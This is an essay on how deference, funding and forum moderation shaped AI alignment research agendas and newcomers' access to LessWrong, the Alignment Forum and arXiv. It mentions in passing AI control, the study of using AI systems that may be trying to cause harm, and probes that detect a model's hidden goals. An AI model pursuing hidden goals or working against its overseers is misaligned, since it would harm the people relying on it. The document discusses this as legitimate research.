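Hendrycks's complaint about mechanistic interpretability is the clearest accusation that senior people made an agenda popular. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supported the agenda. In an April 2025 essay, he described Chris Olah, who leads Anthropic's interpretability work, as one of the first to try systematically to understand all the parts of neural networks. Enthusiasm had spread well beyond Anthropic. People in the field interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) were most excited about mechanistic interpretability, governance research, and black-box evaluations, which test a model by its outputs alone.

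*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) argued that years of effort had failed to explain how AI systems behave. It pointed out that DeepMind had retreated in March 2025, a month before Amodei called for more work and predicted an "MRI for AI" within 5 to 10 years. The newsletter edition of the article says that DeepMind was giving mechanistic interpretability as a whole a lower priority. The AI Frontiers website edition says only that DeepMind researchers were giving a lower priority to sparse autoencoders, the team's leading approach. These are small networks that break a model's internal activity into parts that people can try to label.

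DeepMind later pulled back from some of its other work on mechanistic interpretability, according to Transformer. But many researchers changed their methods without leaving the subject. The *Shallow Review* lists "pragmatic interpretability" as a separate agenda, whose supporters have given up on reverse-engineering a whole network and use simpler tools on particular safety problems, such as detecting a model's hidden goals. These tools include probes, which read information from the network's internal activity, and steering, which changes that activity to alter the model's behaviour. The names under this entry include Neel Nanda of DeepMind, Sam Marks of Anthropic, and Amodei himself.

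This history counts partly against Hendrycks. If Anthropic's leaders had decided what everyone thought of interpretability, DeepMind's researchers would probably not have dropped its leading method just before Amodei called for more interpretability research. Marks, who works for Amodei, says that many interpretability researchers consider their own field unhealthy and full of shoddy work. Christopher Potts, a Stanford professor, wrote in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) that the number of successes was rising fast but that he and his colleagues were used to reactions ranging from scepticism to dismissal.

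Hendrycks has a stronger case about how people came to join interpretability. The demand for supervisors drew in some academics who studied language processing. Saphra and her co-author Sarah Wiegreffe joked about the attractions in a 2024 paper: "Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." A student could choose the subject for the supervision and the grant without having any opinion of Olah.

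Hendrycks's charge would be strongest if grantmakers had followed the opinions of Anthropic's leaders without judging the research themselves. Neither the popularity of interpretability nor DeepMind's retreat from it shows whether they did. People may also have backed interpretability because nobody had a better way to look inside a model. That would have been a reasonable bet in 2020, even if it looks like a poor one now.

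### Respected but short of money

Agent foundations has had nearly the opposite fortune. The Alignment Forum lists Garrabrant and Demski's series first in its recommended reading, and Ngo thinks they and a few others are making very important progress. Yet their agenda has not flourished, which suggests that approval on the forums is not enough.

In the comments on Ngo's essay, one reader complained that people who stayed away from the big AI companies were ignored, however good their research. The reader said nobody was offering Garrabrant podcasts and talks, though he was more intelligent and lucid than the current and former company employees the reader had met. Habryka was surprised, and said that in his circle Garrabrant was very well respected, while having worked at an AI company, especially on making models more capable, was "a pretty big hit to your reputation". The reader then said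 that a YouTube search for Ngo showed his face everywhere, while a search for Garrabrant found only a couple of talks.

Another commenter suggested that Habryka's group respected Garrabrant, while a larger professional group treated company employees as the experts, partly because the companies had so much money. Someone else thought Garrabrant was less famous simply because his work was very technical. Both explanations are plausible, and on either one, Habryka's circle had little power to make a researcher prominent outside it.

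Kulveit told a similar story about funding. At a retreat in early 2023, his Prague group, Alignment of Complex Systems, discussed several easy ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them a place to write out their thoughts. The group kept these ideas unpublished to avoid speeding up AI, and continued working on its theory of agents made up of other agents. He said it got almost no credit for its restraint and had trouble keeping staff and raising funds. A commenter put the group's total funding at around $2 million. Kulveit replied that the difficulties were mainly from 2023 to 2025, and that the group was now growing reasonably fast.

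He guessed that the group would have become richer and more famous if it had developed those ideas. Nobody can check that, but his group had supporters on the forums throughout the lean years. Ngo calls it one of the healthiest parts of the field.

### Newcomers who followed and newcomers who didn't

Another comment on Ngo's essay concerns AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm. The commenter thought that Redwood Research, the non-profit best known for this work, had chosen it for reasons that depended on its own situation, and that many junior people copied Redwood without understanding those reasons and so "kinda wasted their time".

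The commenter partly blamed small grants and training programmes, which they said made junior researchers feel they had to start building something on the third day. The commenter would have preferred them to spend six weeks reading Redwood's posts and then two weeks proposing experiments, and suspected that mentors would have welcomed this if anyone had asked. This is one person's impression, without names or numbers, but it describes how an information cascade could spread through jobs as well as comment threads, since the junior researchers could see what Redwood was doing but not why.

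As a remedy, the same commenter suggested merging many of the field's organisations under one boss, but did not know whether this would be better. It would at least replace guesses about what high-status people want with explicit instructions, although a mistaken boss could misdirect the whole field.

Junior researchers did sometimes challenge their seniors' views successfully. In 2022 Alex Turner, who had recently finished his doctorate, and Quintin Pope, a graduate student, began posting on LessWrong about shard theory. According to this theory, a learning system acquires many separate influences on its decisions, each active in certain situations, and need not have a single goal that it pursues everywhere. They argued that human values worked this way and that trained neural networks could too. This challenged an assumption in many older arguments about AI risk, that a machine would have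 one fixed goal. The theory attracted a great deal of discussion, and Turner went on to mentor other researchers in it. But he had been posting technical work on the forums for years, so his success is weak evidence of how a stranger with the same idea would have been received.

Shimi worried that the usual routes into alignment funnelled newcomers into established agendas, so in 2022 he started Refine, a three-month paid programme in which they could develop their own. One participant, Tamsin Leake, later founded a small organisation, Orthogonal, to pursue her mathematical approach. Her case shows that there were newcomers with their own approaches and that a salary could help them. Refine had only a handful of participants and no comparison group, so it could not show how many others the field was losing.

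### Ngo's accusation

Ngo makes a broader charge in his essay. He believes that alignment researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did a great deal to make AI more powerful while calling what they did safety work, and that the rest of the community let them. He calls this "pessimization", a tendency to produce the opposite of one's stated goal.

One of his examples is WebGPT, an OpenAI project that let a language model browse the internet. Ngo remembers John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, arguing that models would be more honest if they could look things up, and this was enough to attract several researchers who cared about alignment. Ngo believes much of WebGPT's code later went into ChatGPT, whose release brought billions of dollars into AI. Anthropic's first paper also presented training a general language assistant as a way to study alignment directly. The company first had to build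 the assistant, which Ngo considers a predecessor of Claude, Anthropic's commercial chatbot.

Ngo blames the community's failure to object on a fear of criticising the powerful in public and a reluctance to doubt anyone's stated motives. He includes himself in this. He says that proximity to power was a large part of why he joined OpenAI, and he recalls avoiding the thought that its chief executive, Sam Altman, might be insincere. This is a form of deference, but to employers.

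Marks wrote the most detailed defence. He leads Anthropic's team on supervising advanced AI and acknowledged that this gives him an interest in the answer. He thought Christiano was right to study RLHF first and said he would have made the same choice. He argued that a researcher who tests debate without knowing how well the simpler method works can't tell whether the debating helped or the model just benefited from human ratings.

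Marks also thinks that Ngo relies too much on his own sense of which ideas are promising, which could leave Ngo himself open to "intellectual fads". Marks thinks practical results are a good way to find out which insights are real. Ngo replied that the wider field often takes decades to recognise a breakthrough, and that his own opinion of agent foundations had improved as he learned more about it.

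Marks accepted that he should change his career if Christiano's approach had made things worse, but he wasn't convinced that it had. He said that today's models could do much more damage than they do, and that they write out much of their reasoning in words people can monitor. Ngo doubted that anyone could reliably work out how the world would look without this research, and thought many of the good outcomes were luck.

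Without that answer, the growth of RLHF fits two opposite accounts. In Marks's account, researchers chose a sensible first step and it worked, while in Ngo's, they wanted important jobs and accepted whatever argument led to those jobs. An outsider would have seen the same papers and hiring in either case.

Kulveit agreed with much of Ngo's criticism but thought asking people for more integrity would not be enough. He argued that money and status gradually change what people believe, so they rarely feel that they are doing harm for a salary. If he is right, a survey of independent impressions would miss part of the problem, because an OpenAI researcher who had stopped deferring to colleagues years ago might still sincerely hold opinions that suited her employer.

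### Separating the forum from the payroll

Across four of these agendas, money and jobs match the outcomes better than approval on the forums does:

| Agenda | Senior opinion | Money and jobs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Christiano in favour, MIRI sceptical of learning-based alignment | OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all invested | Became a standard way to train chatbots |
| Iterated amplification | Christiano in favour, Yudkowsky against | Little sustained work at OpenAI | Much discussion, few results |
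| Agent foundations | MIRI and Ngo in favour | Mostly small non-profits | Respected on the forums, little known outside |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Olah and Amodei in favour, Hendrycks against | Anthropic, DeepMind and grantmakers | Grew quickly, then partly changed its methods |

The comparison between RLHF and iterated amplification is the most useful, because Christiano backed both. Only RLHF, which companies could use in a product, grew. But four agendas are too few to prove a rule, and grantmakers and executives may have taken their opinions from the forums.

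Funders also steer researchers openly. In its call for proposals on technical AI safety, Open Philanthropy (2025) listed 21 research areas, starred its favourites, and put a dagger beside topics for which it would set a high bar. It advised applicants considering more than one area to avoid those marked with a dagger. A researcher who took that advice would change her agenda because of a few people's judgement, and she might do so even if she had never read LessWrong.

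Suppose a senior figure praises an agenda and 60 of the next 100 newcomers join it. If 60 of the 100 available jobs were already in that agenda, as many could have joined without the praise. A better test would be to track newcomers whose income does not depend on their topic, such as students with unrestricted scholarships. If only 30 in 100 of them chose the agenda, jobs would probably explain much of the difference. If 60 in 100 did, they would have had another reason, such as the senior figure's opinion or the quality of the work.

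Pseudonyms would help distinguish those two reasons. Ngo thinks LessWrong is still fairly meritocratic, and he cited from memory an experiment in which an established writer posted there as "Conor Moreton" and readers rewarded the writing anyway. That is encouraging for essayists, but one writer's success can't show how readers would treat an unfamiliar research agenda.

Even karma is an imperfect measure of what the forum thinks. While writing his essay, Ngo revisited an old post by Shimi, one of the few before ChatGPT to discuss criticism of the AI companies, and found that he had strongly downvoted it. He thinks he did so because he was afraid the alignment community would alienate OpenAI.

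## What kept newcomers out, by their own accounts and the moderators'?

Readers could at least see the post that Ngo downvoted. Other people say they never got that far. Some report that moderators refused them entry, and some that nobody answered their applications. Others complain that insiders dismissed their work after a glance or favoured people they already knew. In the best documented case, the newcomer at first heard nothing and was finally refused, and the only answers in between came through a personal contact.

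### Three applications

Peter Hase, a doctoral student, began writing a review of interpretability research in August 2020 and finished it in April 2021 with Owen Shen, who was already a member of the Alignment Forum. Hase wanted to join too, and he wrote about it in *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*.

Hase applied twice through the Forum's website in 2020, adding details about his research the second time, and heard nothing. In December, Shen wrote on Hase's behalf to a moderator he knew, Ben Pace, who suggested posting the review on LessWrong and letting the moderators promote it. Hase and Shen declined, since Shen could post it on the Forum himself. Hase also did not want it to appear only on LessWrong, which he expected his academic readers to see as a site about rationality.

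Hase applied a third time, saying he was working with a member, and again heard nothing. Shen asked Pace once more in the week before publication. Hase learned only then that people became members mainly by posting on LessWrong until the moderators decided to promote them.

Shen published the review with Hase listed as co-author. Hase could not reply to comments on the Forum, so Shen answered them and made all the corrections. A week or two later, Shen asked whether the review had changed the moderators' minds. Pace said it had not. He said that nobody was responsible for admitting members, and that he would be too busy to look into it for a few weeks.

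Hase wrote that none of this troubled him much personally. He complained that the Forum had been closed to the public for more than six months, and that the moderators might not have seen this as a problem because LessWrong was open.

### Habryka's answers

Habryka apologised and said an application was really an "information submission", which the team took into account when it next decided whom to invite. The form warned that the Forum accepted very few new members, but Hase had expected a reply when he pressed "submit", as most people would.

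Habryka also said that anyone who used the chat button in the corner of the site usually got an answer within 24 hours. Hase had not known what the button was for, and Shen had disabled it years earlier and forgotten about it. Pace had treated Shen's messages as an informal chat among friends. Hase got his only answers through a personal connection to a moderator, but by Habryka's account that connection also kept his case out of the channel where someone would have dealt with it.

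The trouble with the comments was a bug that prevented co-authors of a post from replying unless they were members, although the main author could. Habryka promised a fix within the week. Other readers then reported a worse fault. The Forum showed a comment box to visitors who had not logged in, but if they wrote a comment, pressed the button and logged in to an account without membership, the box and the text disappeared. A researcher who lost a comment this way could easily have concluded that the comment was unwelcome.

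Habryka thought the review was great, but said the moderators had considered Hase's record and refused him because he did not yet meet the bar. Hase would need more highly relevant papers or very good references. The team kept the bar high partly because researchers had told it almost unanimously, before the Forum launched, that they would not take part in an open forum.

But Habryka conceded that the moderators might have a "blindspot" for work like Hase's. He had not followed it closely, partly because interpretability researchers could publish in existing computer science journals more easily than agent foundations researchers could. He had recently come to think the subject was more important, and said he might later "feel really silly" about the decision.

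The moderators wanted a long record of good contributions, but they could recognise one only in places they read. Even if they held everyone to the same standard, it could have been harder for an academic to meet.

A person who helped design the Forum admitted that the standard for membership was "very opaque and unpredictable". The designers found it hard to tell who was suitable, so they set a high bar and tried to make membership matter as little as possible by promoting good work from LessWrong. The same person wrote that this was obviously "not working very well at all".

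Even a member who had used the Forum for some time had not realised that comments regularly came over from LessWrong. Another member had promoted a few comments but never anyone else's post. Habryka confirmed that a few users did almost all of the promoting, so a newcomer who took the official route depended on those users noticing her.

### What the complaint changed

Hase wanted to be able to ask for promotion and get a reason if refused. Habryka objected that explaining every refusal would take two or three full-time staff. He also thought that authors who had spent dozens of hours on a post would resent a flat rejection, whereas on LessWrong they would get some readers whatever the Forum decided. He opposed trial memberships on similar grounds, recalling his disappointment after internships that were never likely to lead to a job.

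Hase replied that people who had been promised one sentence of explanation were unlikely to be angrier at getting it than at getting nothing. He largely won this argument. Habryka later proposed the queue for non-members' submissions that the Forum had opened by August 2021. The queue comes with a promise of one-sentence explanations, almost exactly as Hase had suggested. Hase had also been unaware of the FAQ's comparison of members to curators, and called it "a huge shift in concepts" when Habryka explained it.

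Membership changed much less. According to Transformer, the site's stated policy is that authors must gain "significant trust" from existing members, which they may do by producing a lot of great alignment content and posting it to LessWrong. This is clearer than anything Hase knew when he first applied, but he had asked for an acceptance rate or examples of successful records, and the policy gives neither and still directs academics to LessWrong first.

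A student whom the moderators had turned down got the Forum's rules changed within a few months by criticising them in public. That counts in the moderators' favour. But he also had a co-author inside the Forum, and other people whose applications went unanswered may have given up.

### A ban and a charge of "crankery"

Another newcomer had a much worse time on LessWrong and complained about it on the Effective Altruism Forum. Their first post proposed a life-based measure of whether an AI is aligned. By the newcomer's account, they were first told the post was too simple, so they added detail, and then told it was too complex, so they simplified it. A moderator then told them that he had a policy of not reading it "in enough detail to make the call" and did not expect to approve any version of it as a first post.

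The newcomer had used the chat button, exchanged private messages with a moderator, and emailed the team when the replies stopped. Finally they commented in an open thread, and the moderators banned them. The newcomer called this gatekeeping and wondered how many others had been treated the same way.

Readers can check part of the moderators' side. The site's advice compares a first post to an admissions essay and asks newcomers not to send anything that takes a lot of work to evaluate. The moderator who declined to read closely was following that advice, though the refusal must have sounded harsh. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum who had no part in the decision also found the rejected post scattered and very hard to follow. The newcomer thanked this reader, agreed that the paragraphs could have been in a better order, and said they would have made such changes if they had received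 such feedback earlier.

The ban is harder to judge, because it's unclear from the newcomer's account whether the moderators were punishing persistence or something in the comment itself. In *[New] Rejected Content Section*, the moderators tell authors who disagree with a rejection to message them, raise it in the monthly open thread, or write a post about it. A ban merely for complaining in an open thread would contradict that advice.

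Insiders can also dismiss outside work that they have no power to remove. In a LessWrong discussion of AI Safety Camp, a part-time programme for team research projects, one user criticised the camp partly because an organiser had promoted the work of Forrest Landry. Landry argues that nobody could control AGI well enough to keep it safe. The critic thought Landry's writing was at least 90% likely to be crankery, and cited a remark by Christiano that the whole scientific community would probably think so. When the organiser asked whether his answer to Christiano had been reasonable, the critic replied, "I have no idea because I don't understand it."

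The organiser called this honest, but objected to insiders spreading quick, confident verdicts on arguments far from anything they knew. He said the philosopher Anders Sandberg had spent six hours discussing Landry's argument. He thought even a 5% chance that the argument was sound made it worth investigating, because if it was sound, alignment efforts could not succeed.

The critic had relied on other people's opinions to avoid their own possible bias, and acknowledged that this had flaws. It also meant their verdict on Landry added little to Christiano's. Both may well be right, and nobody can spend six hours on every author who claims to have overturned the field. But a newcomer reading the thread would have seen two insiders agree, even though one of them could not follow the argument.

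The critic did assess one of the camp's projects, the one they knew best. They said they understood it because it cited their own post and they knew Jeremy Gillen, who had worked on it. They estimated that it had taken 24 person-weeks, plus some of Gillen's time. A member of the team put the figure at 12 to 15 person-weeks and added that the participants were beginners working about ten hours a week. By that count, the critic had overestimated the effort by at least 60%.

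### Why strangers cost more

Altair found it easier to take on people he already knew because a stranger's application made him think, "Well, now I have to vet you."

Suppose a small team has one vacancy. The leader knows a competent person who wants it, and 50 strangers also apply, three of whom would be better. If she needs two hours to assess each stranger, finding those three will take her 100 hours. She hires the person she knows, so advertising the job helps none of the strangers, even though she has nothing against them.

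A quick first test would help. If ten minutes per applicant were enough to pick out the ten most promising, she could finish in about 28 hours. But the test might discard the best three, particularly if it rewarded familiarity with the field's customs. Khvostov, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, made a similar point about skilled mid-career people from countries where English is not the main language. Much of the field's material is written as if they already know the culture of effective altruism or LessWrong and a particular style of public reasoning, as well as the technical ideas.

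People disagree about how hard vetting is. One LessWrong commenter claimed that alignment research is unusually easy to evaluate in detail, and easier to check than a builder's work on a house. That is plausible for an experiment that others can repeat, but Landry's critic could not evaluate his argument at all. *AI safety undervalues founders* argues that the field should recruit widely because most smart people are outside it. If weak posts then crowded the forums, moderators could adjust their screening or how much karma affects visibility. LessWrong's moderators have been trying to do this since 2023, and the amount of work has grown.

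### Screening first posts

In 2023 the moderators noticed that many new users had come to talk about AI and had no particular attachment to the site's standards of argument. The trend had been building for years but grew much stronger within a few months. The moderators announced in *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy* that they would probably tighten the rules.

Before the moderators began publishing rejections, they faced an awkward choice whenever a newcomer submitted something poor. They could let it through and leave readers to vote it down, which wasted many people's time and left bad posts in the search results, or they could block it privately, where nobody would notice the moderators' mistakes. Publishing the rejections was a compromise, and the moderators admitted that they often disagreed among themselves.

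The standard reasons for rejection include a lack of "rationality basics", such as making predictions and expressing uncertainty in numbers, which an expert on neural networks could easily lack. The moderators argued that newcomers should feel freer to submit, because a private explanation hurts less than many downvotes. Their draft guide, *[Feedback please] New User's Guide to LessWrong*, predicts that the newcomers who least need help getting a first post approved will worry the most, and that those who most need help will ignore the advice.

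One user who looked through the early rejections came away with more respect for the moderators. The rejections included an article in Chinese, a video message to Yudkowsky and a post by someone who heard voices at night. But the user also found beginners' questions and amateur fiction that would have been fine once a month but not every day. The moderators might therefore have accepted a newcomer's ordinary question in a quiet month and rejected it in a busy one, without changing their standards for what was good.

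Looser screening of AI-written posts can also hurt good newcomers, because readers stop opening posts by new users. In *Wholly AI-generated posts should not be allowed on the EA Forum*, a daily reader of the Effective Altruism Forum, where more of these posts get through, described finding 15 to 20 posts a day, mostly by brand-new users and with a single upvote each. The reader wanted to give genuine newcomers a chance, but had learned that a long, complicated post by a new user was usually AI-written.

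### AI-written submissions

LessWrong adopted rules on AI-written text on 24 March 2025, according to Gwern, in *LLM Acceptable Use Policy*. Nobody has published a full count of submissions and acceptances since then, but moderators and users have mentioned some figures in comments:

| Period | Figure | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4 or 5 AI-written posts submitted a day | A moderator |
| While the 2025 rules applied | About 12 obviously AI-written posts a day, which took 5 to 15 minutes in total to reject | A moderator |
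| February 2026 | 507 posts published | A user's count |
| Six months to early 2026 | About 12 rejections by hand for AI writing, with software making the vast majority | The same user's count |

If the second estimate is right, moderators spent between 25 and 75 seconds on each of these posts. That is hard to reconcile with only a dozen rejections by hand in six months, unless the moderators were mostly confirming what the software had flagged. The figures don't give an acceptance rate for newcomers, because the 507 published posts include those by established users, which are published without review.

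Moderators rely on style because they have so little time. One said in the comments on *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* that he tried to spend only a few minutes on each new user and found stylistic cues very helpful. He was confident that he could usually recognise AI writing, but said that doing so had become a lot harder within a month or two.

The restrictions on AI writing could disadvantage people who write in a second language. One commenter, who said they spoke English fluently, used a language model to check their grammar and technical terms. They said the ideas were entirely their own, but they couldn't guarantee that the result wouldn't look like AI writing. A moderator replied that the site made no exceptions for second-language users or disabilities, because investigating each claim would take too long and the reason for using AI didn't improve the text. Another non-native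 speaker was unsympathetic and suggested risking a few errors or asking a person to read the draft. However, the 2026 rules let authors write in their own language and have a model translate the text word for word, which the moderators say doesn't usually trigger their detectors.

The moderators also acknowledged in *New LessWrong Editor* that they had enforced the 2025 policy fairly consistently on new users but "very inconsistently on existing users". They called this bad, lowered the threshold for automatic rejection and applied it to both groups. But they are still unlikely to approve a first-time user's post if it is mostly AI-written, even if the AI-written passages are labelled correctly.

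Established users can also explain themselves. One said they had dictated several of their popular posts and used a language model to turn the dictation into prose. Moderators looked at the posts, said they were fine, and offered to check similar cases before publication. Another moderator was more worried about AI writing, and would trust it mainly from people who had written, or obviously could write, several posts with at least 100 karma. A good record is evidence that an author checks their work, but first-time posters don't have one yet.

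A user who wanted to publish alignment research produced largely by AI raised the same difficulty. They argued that the people best at directing such research might not be the ones the community already respected, and asked why anyone would spend months on it if readers would treat the result as junk. A moderator answered that current models could not yet do useful alignment research on their own. He thought that, in the meantime, a human expert could verify a result and either write it up or "lean on their reputation" to get people to read it. That option is available only to someone who has a reputation or knows an expert willing to help.

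Some of the rejected posts may be no worse than ones the site publishes. Raemon, a member of the LessWrong team, wrote that some AI-written submissions were roughly as good as the bottom quarter of LessWrong's content. He thought that quarter was below the standard the site should hold, but the moderators let it in because checking it properly would take too much work. He wanted to keep the AI-written posts out because there could be far more of them and readers would not know whether anyone stood behind their claims. Richard, a newcomer in 2026, argued for the opposite policy in *A letter to the Editor*. He had read the published rejections to learn the rules and was surprised by how many cited AI writing. Asking for "quality control, not a purity test", he accepted that moderators should block blatant cases but wanted informative posts to get through even if an AI had helped.

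### What a sample could measure

These complaints don't show how often the moderators wrongly exclude people. The people who complained could be most of those the moderators misjudged or only a few of them, and some will have deserved rejection. People who complain in public tend to be persistent and confident, which may be why Hase and the banned newcomer both appear in the record. The record doesn't include people who received one curt message and went back to their laboratories.

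The published rejections make a better test possible. Researchers could draw 200 at random, remove the authors' names and the moderators' reasons, and mix them with first posts that the moderators accepted. Several judges would then decide which posts deserved publication. Half should be alignment researchers who seldom use LessWrong, because regular users may share the moderators' blind spots. If the judges decided that 10 of the 200 rejected posts deserved publication, the estimated error rate would be 5%, and the true rate would probably lie between about 2.5% and 9%. At a dozen rejections a day, a 5% error rate would mean more than 200 wrongly rejected posts a year.

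AI-written posts would need their own sample, since they might otherwise make up most of a shared one. It is also unclear what would count as a mistake in rejecting them. For example, *Is Intelligence a Process Rather Than an Entity?* mentions "fractal cognition" and proposes that intelligence emerges from connections between things. The moderators rejected it as "LLM-generated content". A judge could agree that an LLM wrote it and still find the idea worth discussing, or disagree and still reject the post for being vague.

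The LessWrong team could measure how often the software mistakes human writing for machine writing by running it on posts from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, almost all of which people must have written. If it flagged a larger share of the posts by non-native speakers, the commenter who worried about grammar checks would have a strong case.

Any sample of rejected posts would miss people who read the rules and decided not to submit anything. It would also miss the Alignment Forum's decisions about whom to invite. Hase's three applications would have been left out because nobody had formally rejected them.

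## Is public posting more open than academic credentialing?

Habryka thought Hase was judging the Alignment Forum by a standard that academia doesn't meet. He argued that academics hold most of their discussions in private, and he could think of almost no field that held as much of its discussion in public. Someone who disagrees with a journal article will find it nearly impossible to reply in the journal. On LessWrong, a critic can reply under a post the same day, without a degree or an employer. If the comment is relevant and good, it usually appears on the Alignment Forum within a day.

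Habryka also thought that Forum membership should be compared with editing a journal or sitting on a conference committee, not with publishing a paper. He considered those positions at least as hard to get and even more opaque. He thought the fair comparison with submitting a paper was writing a LessWrong post and perhaps messaging the moderators about it, which takes much less work.

LessWrong also publishes its rejections, whereas journals send theirs privately, which keeps outsiders from checking whether the editor was right. A post that readers merely dislike stays up with a low score, and somebody may find it years later and decide the readers were wrong.

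Academia was also less open to this subject than its formal rules suggest. Hase himself wrote in 2021 that applicants for professorships avoided mentioning long-term AI safety in their job talks because they knew they would lose the offer, except perhaps at Berkeley. Academic publishing is also slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, a delay he compared to three years in any other field.

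### An easier time at a conference

Hase replied that he had found it easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference and discuss it with other researchers than to get his post onto the Alignment Forum. Habryka answered that the conference looked like the higher barrier to someone outside academia. They were probably both right, since Hase had learned to write conference papers as part of his doctorate.

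Hase and Habryka also meant different things by "closed". Hase considered conferences open because anybody could submit a paper and, if reviewers accepted it, attend and join the discussion, and considered the Forum closed because a stranger had no direct way in. Habryka cared more about how much effort it took to get an idea in front of other researchers and get their feedback.

Shah suggested dropping the word and asking separately who could read the discussion and who could write in it. He had always thought the Forum made alignment research easier to read than academic work. After hearing the moderators' explanation, he decided it was also easier to write for. He hadn't thought so before because, although he was one of the Forum's best-known contributors, he had seen no sign that anyone systematically decided which LessWrong posts to promote. He predicted that academics would still see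 the Forum as the more closed of the two.

Hase expected the same reaction. He imagined telling colleagues about a great forum on AI safety, then having to explain what rationality was, because they could take part only by posting on a different site, about rationality, and hoping that a member noticed. A few months later the Forum opened a queue for outside submissions, which removed much of this difficulty, so the Forum now fares better in the comparison than it did when Hase made it.

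Conferences have their own customs. Shah pointed out that contributors must follow a field's norms, many of which have little to do with quality and are known only to insiders. Some safety researchers outside academia gave Krueger this reason for not publishing in machine learning venues: "We don't know how to write ML papers."

The table compares the two forums with a machine learning conference and with arXiv, the website where researchers in computing, physics and mathematics post papers without waiting for peer review:

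| | LessWrong | Alignment Forum | arXiv | Conference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may submit? | Anyone with an account | Anyone, since August 2021 | Authors with an endorsement in their subject | Anyone |
| Who decides? | A moderator for a first post, then readers' votes | Moderators, or members who promote LessWrong posts | An endorser, then arXiv's moderators | Reviewers and programme chairs |
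| How long is the wait? | None, once a moderator has approved a first post | Up to three days | Usually days, after endorsement | About three months at the fastest |
| Does a refusal come with reasons? | Usually | At least one sentence | An endorser need not give any | Yes, in written reviews |
| Are names hidden? | No, but authors may use pseudonyms | No, but authors may use pseudonyms | No | Often, from reviewers |
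| What must a newcomer know? | Earlier discussion on the site | The same, and what members count as alignment research | Someone who can endorse her | How to write a conference paper |

A conference also guarantees that somebody will read the work. Even an unknown author's paper goes to several reviewers, who have to write an assessment of it. LessWrong publishes almost any competent post, but nobody has to read it. When Cohen complained about the response to his pessimistic agent, his post on the Alignment Forum had 22 upvotes and one comment.

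### arXiv's new rule

Until recently, anyone at a university could post to arXiv almost as easily as to LessWrong, because first-time authors needed only an email address from a reputable institution. Since 21 January 2026, they have needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field, according to Library Learning Space (2026). The chair of arXiv's editorial council said the change was meant to curb a rising number of fraudulent submissions.

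People who already work with established authors can sometimes avoid asking for an endorsement. arXiv's *Math Endorsement* page says that an author may be endorsed automatically if she has an institutional email address and has claimed her share of a paper that a co-author submitted. Everyone else has to find an endorser. arXiv recommends someone the author knows personally, such as her thesis adviser, and considers it inappropriate to email large numbers of strangers.

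arXiv endorsers should either know the author or look at the work, and should check that the paper belongs in the subject, but they don't review it. If an endorser refuses, only arXiv's administrators find out. A doctoral student may only need to send her supervisor one short email to get endorsed. An independent researcher with no contacts has to persuade a stranger to vouch for her, or go straight to a journal or conference.

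arXiv has also become stricter about text written by AI. It will ban authors for a year if they submit AI-generated material that they evidently haven't checked, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*. One telltale sign is a chatbot's leftover offer to make further changes. After the ban, a peer-reviewed venue has to accept an author's work before arXiv will take it. arXiv recently received more than 30,000 submissions in a month for the first time, over twice as many as in 2020.

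LessWrong and arXiv both receive many machine-written submissions, but they screen them differently. LessWrong's moderators judge the text, which disadvantages people who write like a language model. arXiv requires someone to vouch for the author, so a capable writer without contacts now has a better chance on LessWrong.

### What a famous name is worth to a reviewer

If academic reviewers judged papers purely on merit, conferences and journals would have a strong claim to be fairer than a forum where everyone can see who wrote what. In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) tested whether reviewers do this, using a real paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university. Smith had about 54,000 citations and Inoua had 42.

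A finance journal invited about 3,300 researchers to review the paper. Some saw only Smith's name, some saw only Inoua's, and some saw neither. The paper had never appeared online, so reviewers could not look up the authors. In the main comparison, the invitation gave no name and reviewers found out who had written the paper only when they received it. This ensured that Smith's name could not attract a different sort of reviewer. The journal received 313 reports under these conditions:

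| Name on the paper | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor changes |
|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65% | 10% |
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Smith | 23% | 59% |

Reviewers who saw Smith's name also rated the paper's organisation, figures and tables higher, though these were the same in every copy. A Nobel Prize might be a good reason to trust his conclusions more than a beginner's, but it isn't a reason to rate the same tables as clearer.

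The experiment used one paper, in one journal, with about as wide a gap in fame as economics allows. The penalty for being unknown was also less certain than the advantage of being famous. Reviewers who accepted an invitation naming Inoua were milder than those who accepted without knowing the author, and the difference between Inoua's results and the anonymous paper's was then no longer statistically significant.

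In the experiment, 28.5% of those who answered an invitation with Inoua's name on it agreed to review the paper, compared with 38.5% for Smith's. Readers on LessWrong also see the author's name before they choose what to open, so the experiment suggests that a newcomer there may have fewer but more sympathetic readers.

A pseudonym doesn't solve this problem, because a new user called "Bluebird42" is still an unknown author competing with famous ones, as Inoua was. To be treated like the anonymous paper, the user would need a site that hid everyone's name.

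Many conferences hide authors' names from reviewers. *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) compared reviewing with and without authors' names at a conference on web search and data mining. Tomkins and Zhang, who were in charge of the conference's programme, split the reviewers at random into two groups. Each paper went to two reviewers who could see the authors' names and employers and two who could not.

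Tomkins and colleagues estimated that seeing the authors' names multiplied a reviewer's odds of giving a positive review by 1.63 for papers with a famous author, 1.58 for papers from top universities and 2.10 for papers from top companies. If a reviewer who couldn't see the names had a 50% chance of recommending a paper, seeing a famous name would raise that chance to about 62%, and seeing a top company's name would raise it to about 68%.

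Reviewers also bid for the papers they wanted before reading them. Those who saw authors' names bid for 22% fewer papers and favoured top institutions. This complicates the result, because reviewers in the two groups may have had different reasons for requesting the famous authors' papers they were assigned. The experiment also ended before the final decisions, so it measured reviewers' recommendations, not how many papers were accepted because of a name.

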